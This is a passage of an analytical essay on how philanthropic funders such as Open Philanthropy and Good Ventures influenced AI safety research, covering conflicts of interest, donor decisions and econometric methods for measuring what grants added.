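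Cotra's colleagues reasonably objected that working out such a theory takes months, during which little money goes out. They argued that the funder would probably still be uncertain at the end and would spread its money anyway, so it might as well rely on advisers from the start. Cotra replied that the preparation changes the details of decisions, because a grantmaker who understands a subject can help researchers improve their ideas.

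As a compromise, she judged renewals and people who approached Open Philanthropy because they already knew it mainly on their track record and commitment to reducing the risk of an AI takeover. She kept the more demanding standard for a few initiatives of her own, chiefly the benchmark call, which she described as by far the narrowest and most thoroughly justified technical call Open Philanthropy had issued. She was fairly happy with the result but accepted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort on each.

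The organization's leaders were sceptical too, though they let her try. Holden Karnofsky, the manager she used to argue with about such questions, had left, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI. She also found it hard to hire people who shared her approach. She said the attempt was "not a wild success".

If Open Philanthropy mainly picked people, it had less control over their topics, which weakens the claim that it imposed a research agenda on interpretability. But a grantmaker can most easily judge whether someone "cares about AI safety" if they have friends in common, so this method would tend to favour people inside the community. An academic with no interest in AI takeover would have had a harder time getting funded, however good their work.

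Cotra is describing many decisions that other people made several years earlier, and she had stayed off their team partly because she disliked its approach. But she had little reason to make her own employer sound less rigorous than it was.

### Personal ties and who gave advice

The best-documented tie in evaluations is Cotra's marriage to Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy disclosed it in the 2023 benchmark call, and it kept METR from applying. Open Philanthropy still recommended METR's tools in the call and said that most tasks built to METR's technical standard would probably be eligible. It had a good independent reason to do so, since the British government's institute was already using the standard.

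The call also names 13 outsiders who commented on a draft. They include Christiano, Beth Barnes of METR, and several people whose groups later received benchmark grants: Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang of Stanford. Liang's team won the largest known grant from the call.

Someone who comments on a draft learns early what the funder wants and may influence it, which is an advantage over other applicants even if everyone behaves well. But Liang's earlier work on benchmarks would have made him a strong candidate anyway, and a funder that consulted only people with no interest in applying would have had few experts to choose from.

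A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to decide wrongly, but it does not show that they did. One way to show bias would be to have conflicted staff and independent reviewers score the same proposals, and find that the staff consistently scored their friends' proposals higher than the reviewers did. Nobody has published such a comparison for these grants.

The conflict probably cost METR money. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, wrote that ARC and METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's funding because of it. He thought that a large part of other donors' money had gone to them instead, and that this left other groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

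Leading figures at Open Philanthropy also had ties to Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, helped lead Open Philanthropy until he left, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

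The disclosure was unusually frank, but it concerned a different company and came before Anthropic existed. In these two fields, the decision that most invites suspicion is the 2021 call for interpretability research, which Anthropic's Chris Olah wrote. Given his standing in the field, a funder with no connection to the company might easily have asked him too. The 2025 call discouraged applicants from proposing small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which shows some independence from Anthropic's agenda. But Karnofsky had left by then, so it is weak evidence about earlier years.

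Some critics see the influence of the personal ties in Open Philanthropy's support for evaluations and company safety policies, which they think rested on too much trust in AI companies. This is a disagreement about strategy. The ties could explain that trust, but so could an honest belief that companies would act on good tests.

### What one donor's decision could do

The clearest case of a donor closing off a subject was Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to leave several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and, by default, not to enter new ones. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave research on the possible moral status of digital minds as an example of work that his staff had wanted to support but Good Ventures would not fund. He called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

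Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a full list of the areas. Habryka, whose own organization had lost access to Open Philanthropy's money, objected that the change worked more like a blacklist of people and associations, because an organization that did some unwelcome work could lose support for everything else. Moskovitz partly conceded the point, saying he could not assess every grantee and had needed to make broad decisions.

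Moskovitz denied that he was only worried about bad publicity. Each additional area also used up his attention, energy and political influence, which were more limited than his money. He felt responsible for what he funded, had disagreed with too many past results to trust applicants by default, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He acknowledged that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect.

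Delegating the choice would not have solved Moskovitz's problem. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, but his staff warned him that the public would still hold him responsible. Something similar had happened to him in San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting a controversial politician. He had not voted for the politician, and his only connection was an earlier grant to a group that later supported the man.

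Other donors filled some of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out more than $19 million in its 2024 round, though it had planned to give at most $15 million. One of its advisers estimated that groups Good Ventures would not or could not fund still had to meet a funding standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did.

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups. This fits earlier complaints that these groups had struggled to get funding from Good Ventures. Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka announced in 2026.

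Evaluations and interpretability are not known to have lost funding in this episode, but the same two donors could have made the same choice about either field for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The remaining limits on funding also mattered. Lewars quotes Coefficient Giving as telling outside donors that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. A funder has some incentive to make such opportunities sound attractive, but the estimate implies that Coefficient Giving knew of very good projects its main donor was not funding.

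### Would several large funders do better?

Lewars wants wealthy AI company staff to build rivals to Coefficient Giving instead of just giving it more money. Several funders could correct one another's mistakes, and a rejection from any one of them would matter less. But harmful projects would also be more likely to get funded, because each would need only one funder's support.

Suppose each funder has a 50 percent chance of approving a good project and a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful one. If five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one approves rises to 97 percent for the good project and 41 percent for the harmful one. Whether five funders are better than one depends on how much damage the harmful project would do. An ordinary interpretability paper would do very little, but a benchmark that explains how to make a biological weapon could be worse than no benchmark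 at all.

Lewars thinks a handful of professional funders who shared their assessments could avoid most of the harmful projects. Sharing assessments would also make their decisions less independent, and new funders might hire grantmakers from the existing ones. He suggests recruiting more widely, including from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That could bring in people with long experience of running grants, though few would know how to judge a proposal on sparse autoencoders.

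## Which methods can separate the effect of money from researchers' own momentum?

It is hard to tell from a list of grants whether funders changed AI safety research, because the list leaves out the applicants they rejected. Economists have had more success studying medical research, where the American government keeps records of both successful and rejected applicants. Their results suggest that a grant can add much less research than it pays for, especially when rejected applicants can find money elsewhere.

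Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI safety grants. Existing counts, such as MATS's estimate of about 500 technical researchers, are mostly snapshots of people or money without a comparison group. But several of the economists' methods would work here if funders released the necessary records.

### Applicants just above and below the line

Regression discontinuity compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. For example, a funder might score proposals out of 100 and fund those above 70. People who scored 71 are probably no better at research than people who scored 69, so if they later publish much more, the grant is the likely reason. To estimate the effect, analysts fit one line to the results of applicants below 70 and another to the results of those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at 70.

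Funders do not always follow the scores exactly. Dividing the increase in output at the line by the increase in the chance of a grant corrects for this. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant from 20 to 70 percent and average output by half a paper, the effect of a grant is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or one paper.

The method fails if reviewers can move a favoured proposal above the funding cutoff. It also measures the effect of money only for applicants near that cutoff. The strongest applicants may gain less from a grant because other funders want them too, or more because they use the money better.

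*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used data on everyone who applied for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. It isolated the effect of winning a grant by using the way NIH turns application scores into awards. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent.

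That percentage implies that similar applicants without the grant published about 14 papers in the same period. The $1.7 million surely paid for more than one paper, but most of the papers it paid for would have been published anyway. Jacob and Lefgren suggest this is because several funders compete to support good scientists, so those NIH rejects can often get money elsewhere.

Researchers who wanted to work on AI safety in 2022 had far fewer places to apply than NIH applicants did, so failing to get a grant probably reduced their research output more. That difference has probably shrunk as new funders and employers have appeared.

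To use this method on AI safety grants, a researcher would need each applicant's score and the funder's decision. Open Philanthropy's ranked list from after the FTX collapse covered groups that already had grants, so a researcher could use it only to estimate the effect of renewing a grant. MATS is more promising because the applicants its mentors wanted but it could not afford to admit in the winter of 2023–24 would be a good comparison group for the last fellows it admitted.

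### Accidents in the funding rules

Funding rules sometimes give one group more money than another for reasons unrelated to merit. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found an example in how NIH chooses grants. A panel of specialists in a field such as cell signalling ranks all the applications that use that field's methods, whatever disease they concern. Each application also belongs to a disease-specific institute, which funds its applications in order of panel rank until its budget runs out.

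If the cell-signalling panel ranks two applications equally, the one on cancer may therefore win funding while the one on heart disease does not, because the cancer institute had enough money that year to fund applications further down its list. Azoulay and colleagues called the extra money a "windfall" and compared research areas that had equally good applications but different windfalls.

They then traced companies' use of the research by linking each grant to the papers it supported and each paper to the patents that cited it. In the 2017 revision of their paper, an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address, so a study of only the intended disease would have missed them.

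Public research can also displace work that companies would have done. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues counted all patents on related subjects, including those that did not cite any NIH-funded paper. If companies had cut back their own research in response to the grants, the total would have risen by less. A study of interpretability grants would need the same precaution, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on many of the same problems as the grantees.

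The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records might contain similar accidents of funding, because its advisers change between rounds. If the fund chooses advisers before it knows who will apply, some groups get more money merely because that round's advisers like their kind of work.

### People who look alike on paper

Many funders do not use scores or will not release them. Researchers can instead compare grant recipients with similar people who did not receive the grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this method to study the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that says it funds "people, not projects". Its investigators get at least one long appointment, a lenient first review and freedom to change subject, whereas NIH grants are shorter and tied to a particular project.

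The researchers followed 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They did not know who the runners-up were, so they used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes for comparison. From each scientist's publications, earlier funding and other characteristics, they estimated p, the chance that the institute would have appointed that person. Each prizewinner then counted in the comparison with a weight of

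p ÷ (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 75 percent chance of appointment gets a weight of three, and one with a 25 percent chance gets a weight of one third. The weighted group should be similar to the real investigators in every respect the researchers measured.

Compared with the prizewinners, the investigators published 39 percent more papers after their appointment and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and they took up newer subjects. These results are what one would expect if long, flexible support encourages people to take risks.

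The study's weak point is that the institute's judges may have seen promise that did not show up in the data. The investigators also had generous research budgets, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of freedom from that of money. Still, Open Philanthropy's general support for Redwood Research was closer to a Howard Hughes appointment than to an NIH grant, and Redwood used its freedom to drop interpretability and start work on AI control. A funder that backs people in this way should expect some abandoned projects, which are not in themselves a sign that it chose badly.

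### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Howard Hughes investigators choose their own new subjects. In a call for proposals, the funder chooses the subject, and getting researchers to move to it is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies who answers NIH's calls for research on particular topics, such as brain tumours in children. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million.

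In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, inferred the cost of changing subject from scientists' decisions to apply for funding. If scientists whose earlier work is far from a topic apply only when a call offers more money, the extra money indicates how much they dislike the move. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to make a 30 percent change in subject. Changes of that size are common, but the sum is much larger than any of NIH's usual grants.

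Getting scientists to change topic even slightly is expensive. In the online appendix to the 2020 paper, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and a more typical one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. It would take about four times as much NIH money to get the virologist to choose the more typical project. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the difference as $1 million a year.

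Scientists mostly respond to funding calls for work they already do. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the amount of money on offer affects who applies, but much less than how closely the call matches a scientist's past research.

The 2023 benchmark call fits this pattern fairly well, since several recipients had already built similar benchmarks. Daniel Kang and He He are exceptions, having moved to research on hacking from other subjects, and each received far less than $4 million. AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biologists, because they mainly need new code and rented computing, whereas a single piece of equipment in a biology laboratory often costs more than $100,000.

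Fellowships may also have steered the field at a lower cost per person than calls for proposals did. Myers studied scientists who were already experienced enough to apply for large grants, whereas a MATS fellow who has not yet specialized has much less to give up by changing subject.

Myers also measured the effects of the calls by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Open Philanthropy announced its first alignment awards in April 2022, so researchers could now start checking whether those recipients have drifted back to their old subjects.

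In the published version of his study, however, Myers found that the scientists who pursue targeted calls may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

### Topics in the call and topics left out

So far the comparisons have been between people. Difference-in-differences can compare whole topics, such as those a call names and similar ones it leaves out. If N is the number of papers per year on the named topics and U is the number on the unnamed ones, the estimated effect of the call is

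(N after − N before) − (U after − U before)

Subtracting the growth of the unnamed topics removes anything that helped all of them equally, such as the excitement after ChatGPT's release.

Plain counts can mislead when the topics start at different sizes. If the named topics grow from 10 papers a year to 40 while the unnamed ones grow from 40 to 100, the formula gives 30 − 60, or −30, which would suggest that the call did harm. But the named topics quadrupled while the others grew by a factor of 2.5, so the named topics ended up 60 percent larger than they would have been at the slower rate. Comparing growth rates is usually better in a fast-growing field, and researchers do this by putting the logarithms of the counts into the same formula.

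The method assumes that both sets of topics would have grown at the same rate without the call. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) took unusual care over this assumption in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They matched each of 11,539 topics associated with a scientific prize to five others from the same discipline that had grown at about the same rate in the ten years before the prize. They compared growth on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 percent more papers than the matched ones and attracting 37 percent more newcomers.

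Even so, Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Experts on a prize committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication record shows it. Similarly, Chris Olah knew what his own team at Anthropic was working on when he wrote the 2021 interpretability call. The topics he named might well have grown faster than others without Open Philanthropy's money. There was also little earlier growth to use in matching them with other topics, since the first Circuits articles had appeared only about 20 months before the call.

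Other calls could produce the opposite error. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to attract work on subjects for which the agency has no active grants. If scientists neglect a subject because it is difficult or dull, it would probably have grown slowly without the call, and a simple comparison would understate what the call achieved. This is a greater risk for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which asked for alternatives to the most popular interpretability methods.

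Jin and colleagues also checked whether the prizewinning topics grew because they had more grant money. Among 2,853 of them with NIH funding, funding was about the same before and after the prize. Attention alone may therefore be enough to attract researchers to a topic. A call for proposals also attracts attention, so comparing topics would measure the combined effect of the announcement and the money. To separate the two, one could check whether researchers who never applied also moved towards the topics named in the call.

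Comparing topics works best when a policy affects a small, well-defined subject. In 2001 the United States restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers 2016) describes a study by Furman and others that compared American scientists with foreign ones before and after the change. The Americans fell 30 to 40 percent behind, which shows that the money mattered, but they recovered within a few years, largely by working with people in other countries.

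Myers contrasts this with President Obama's BRAIN Initiative, which involved six federal agencies and more than 20 other organizations. The initiative covered so many fields that it is unclear what to compare them with. AI safety in 2023 was closer to the BRAIN Initiative than to stem cells, since companies, governments and philanthropists all increased their spending within months of one another. A study of a single funding call is much more likely to isolate the effect of money than a study of the whole field.

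### Acknowledgements, dates and recipients' own accounts

Counting papers that thank a funder is easy because most AI papers are free to read. A researcher could collect every interpretability paper from 2020 to 2025, search the acknowledgements for funders' names, and follow citations to see who used the results. This would show how much research the money supported and how widely that research was used, including in ways nobody had planned.

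The count would miss some philanthropically funded work. Employees of a group that receives general support, such as Redwood, may have no particular grant to thank, and a lot of early research appeared as forum posts without formal acknowledgements. The count would also give a funder full credit for a paper with 23 authors even if it supported only one of them. Dividing the credit equally among the authors would help, though it assumes they all contributed the same amount.

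A bigger problem is that an acknowledgement shows who paid for the work but not whether it would have happened without the money, or even whether the funder wanted it. Azoulay and colleagues give an example in their study of Howard Hughes investigators. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH with three projects. The reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. NIH funded him anyway, and the money allowed him to put almost all his effort into the third project, which later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

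Knowing when a project began can rule out some claims that a funder deserves credit for it. If a team's code repository or private drafts show that the project began before the call for proposals was public, the call did not inspire it, though the grant may still have helped to finish it. Work that began afterwards could be a response to the call or to the same news that prompted the funder to issue it. For Cybench, the useful records would be the date of Stanford's application and the early history of the project's code.

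Software can also measure how much a proposal differs from the applicant's earlier work. The tool Myers used scores two documents as more similar when they share many terms, especially rare ones. In AI papers, a shared mention of "superposition" would count for more than a shared mention of "training". A proposal that is similar to the funder's call but very different from the applicant's earlier work suggests that the funder changed the applicant's direction. If the proposal is similar to both the call and the earlier work, the funder probably just found someone already doing the work.

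The most direct method is to ask recipients what they would have done without the money. MATS has done this with its fellows, but gratitude may bias their answers. Applicants have a different reason to exaggerate how much the money matters, because funders are more likely to support people who seem to need it.

A funder could reduce both problems by having an outside researcher ask all applicants, before it decides, how likely they would be to do the project if rejected. The researcher would keep the answers confidential and could later check what the rejected applicants did. If they had given themselves a 30 percent chance on average but half of them did the project anyway, the winners' estimates are probably too low as well.

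### An invented example of 200 papers

How much of a field's growth a funder can take credit for depends heavily on facts that acknowledgements do not reveal. In an invented example, a field grows from 20 papers a year to 200, and 60 of the 200 thank a funder that supported none of the original 20. The funder might claim credit for 60 of the 180 additional papers a year, or a third of the growth.

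That claim is correct only if none of the 60 papers would have existed without the funder and they had no effect on anyone else's work. Let q be the chance that a funded paper would have been written anyway. Let s be the number of extra papers that people without grants write because of each paper that the funding really added, for example by using its software. The share of growth due to the funder is then

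60 × (1 − q) × (1 + s) ÷ 180

Some researchers who wrote the added papers would otherwise have written about another safety topic. Their papers make this field larger without adding to the total amount of safety research. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that half the added papers are of this kind.

| Chance that funded papers would exist anyway (q) | Extra unfunded papers for each paper added (s) | Papers due to the funder | Share of the field's growth | Share that is also new to AI safety |
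|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 17% | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | 12 | 7% | 3% |
| 0% | 2 | 180 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 90 | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 2 | 36 | 20% | 10% |

The same 60 acknowledgements are consistent with the funder having caused 7 percent of the growth or all of it. The effect on other authors can also be negative. If funded groups hire people away from unfunded ones, so that each added paper means half a paper fewer elsewhere in the field, s is −0.5. With q at 50 percent, the funder's share falls to 8 percent.

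Jacob and Lefgren's result gives a rough idea of what q might be in an established field. If a typical winner thanked NIH in five papers over five years, and the grant added only one of them, then the other four would have been written anyway and q would be 80 percent. The figure of five papers is a guess, and q was probably lower for AI safety in 2022, when researchers had fewer other funders to turn to.

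The value of s probably varies even more between papers. A new public tool or benchmark can save dozens of teams months of work, while most papers attract few readers. An average for a whole field could therefore depend on two or three grants. The value of s also depends on the year chosen, since some of the added papers would have appeared without the funding, but later.

### A study of the 2023 benchmark call

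The 2023 benchmark call would be easier to study than the 2021 interpretability call, which had only about six winners in that area and overlapped with Anthropic's own research. Each applicant to the benchmark call had to propose a specific set of tasks for AI agents, so a researcher could check whether anyone built the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy rejected. This would directly estimate q, the number that the invented example depends on most.

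The comparison group should be proposals that Open Philanthropy seriously considered but rejected, because weak proposals would probably have failed with or without funding. If the staff did not score the proposals, outside experts could rate them now without being told which were funded. The experts would recognise some, such as Cybench, and would need to flag them. The researcher could then check whether excluding those proposals changed the result.

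The main outcome would be whether a public benchmark similar to the one proposed appeared within two years of the decision. That period ends by December 2026 for every proposal Open Philanthropy decided on by December 2024. The study should also record how many months each benchmark took, who paid for it, and whether an AI company or government used it to test a model.

The main difficulty is the small sample. The 11 known grants average about $1.17 million, so $25 million would have paid for about 21. Suppose 80 percent of the winners built their benchmark and 40 percent of the rejected finalists did. A study would need about 23 proposals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. If 60 percent of the rejected finalists had built theirs, it would need about 80 in each group. A study of the 2023 call alone could therefore detect a large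 effect but would probably miss a moderate one.

Other studies have dealt with small numbers by combining competitions. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) had only 190 applicants from one Russian competition in medicine, of whom 46 won, and pooled its results with those of similar studies in other countries. Here, a researcher could add the 2025 call for capability evaluations and the AI Safety Fund's second round, which had more than 100 proposals and 11 winners. Two full years of results for both won't be available until late 2027.

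Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would have to release:

- every proposal, with the date it arrived and the amount requested
- reviewers' scores or comments, and the date of each decision
- the dates and amounts of payments
- any contact between staff and the applicant before the proposal arrived
- conflicts of interest that affected who could apply or who reviewed the proposal

Applicants did not expect strangers to read their rejected proposals, so the funder could give the records to an independent researcher who agreed not to publish names. The funder should avoid relying on applicants who volunteer, because rejected applicants who built their benchmark anyway would probably be the most eager to take part, and their success would make the grants look less important than they were.

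The groups could also affect one another. A rejected applicant might have dropped a hacking benchmark because Cybench had just appeared. Without the Stanford grant, the applicant might have built something similar, so the comparison would exaggerate what the grants added to the field. Interviews with rejected applicants could show how often this happened.

Future calls could avoid much of this guesswork by using a lottery for close decisions. The funder would accept the proposals it judged strong, reject those it judged weak, and draw lots among the rest. Chance alone would decide which of these got funded, and the funder would give up little, since its staff had no strong preference among them. The lottery would not measure the effect of funding on proposals outside that group. It would also be of little use for start-up grants to organizations like Apollo, because a funder makes too few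 to compare.
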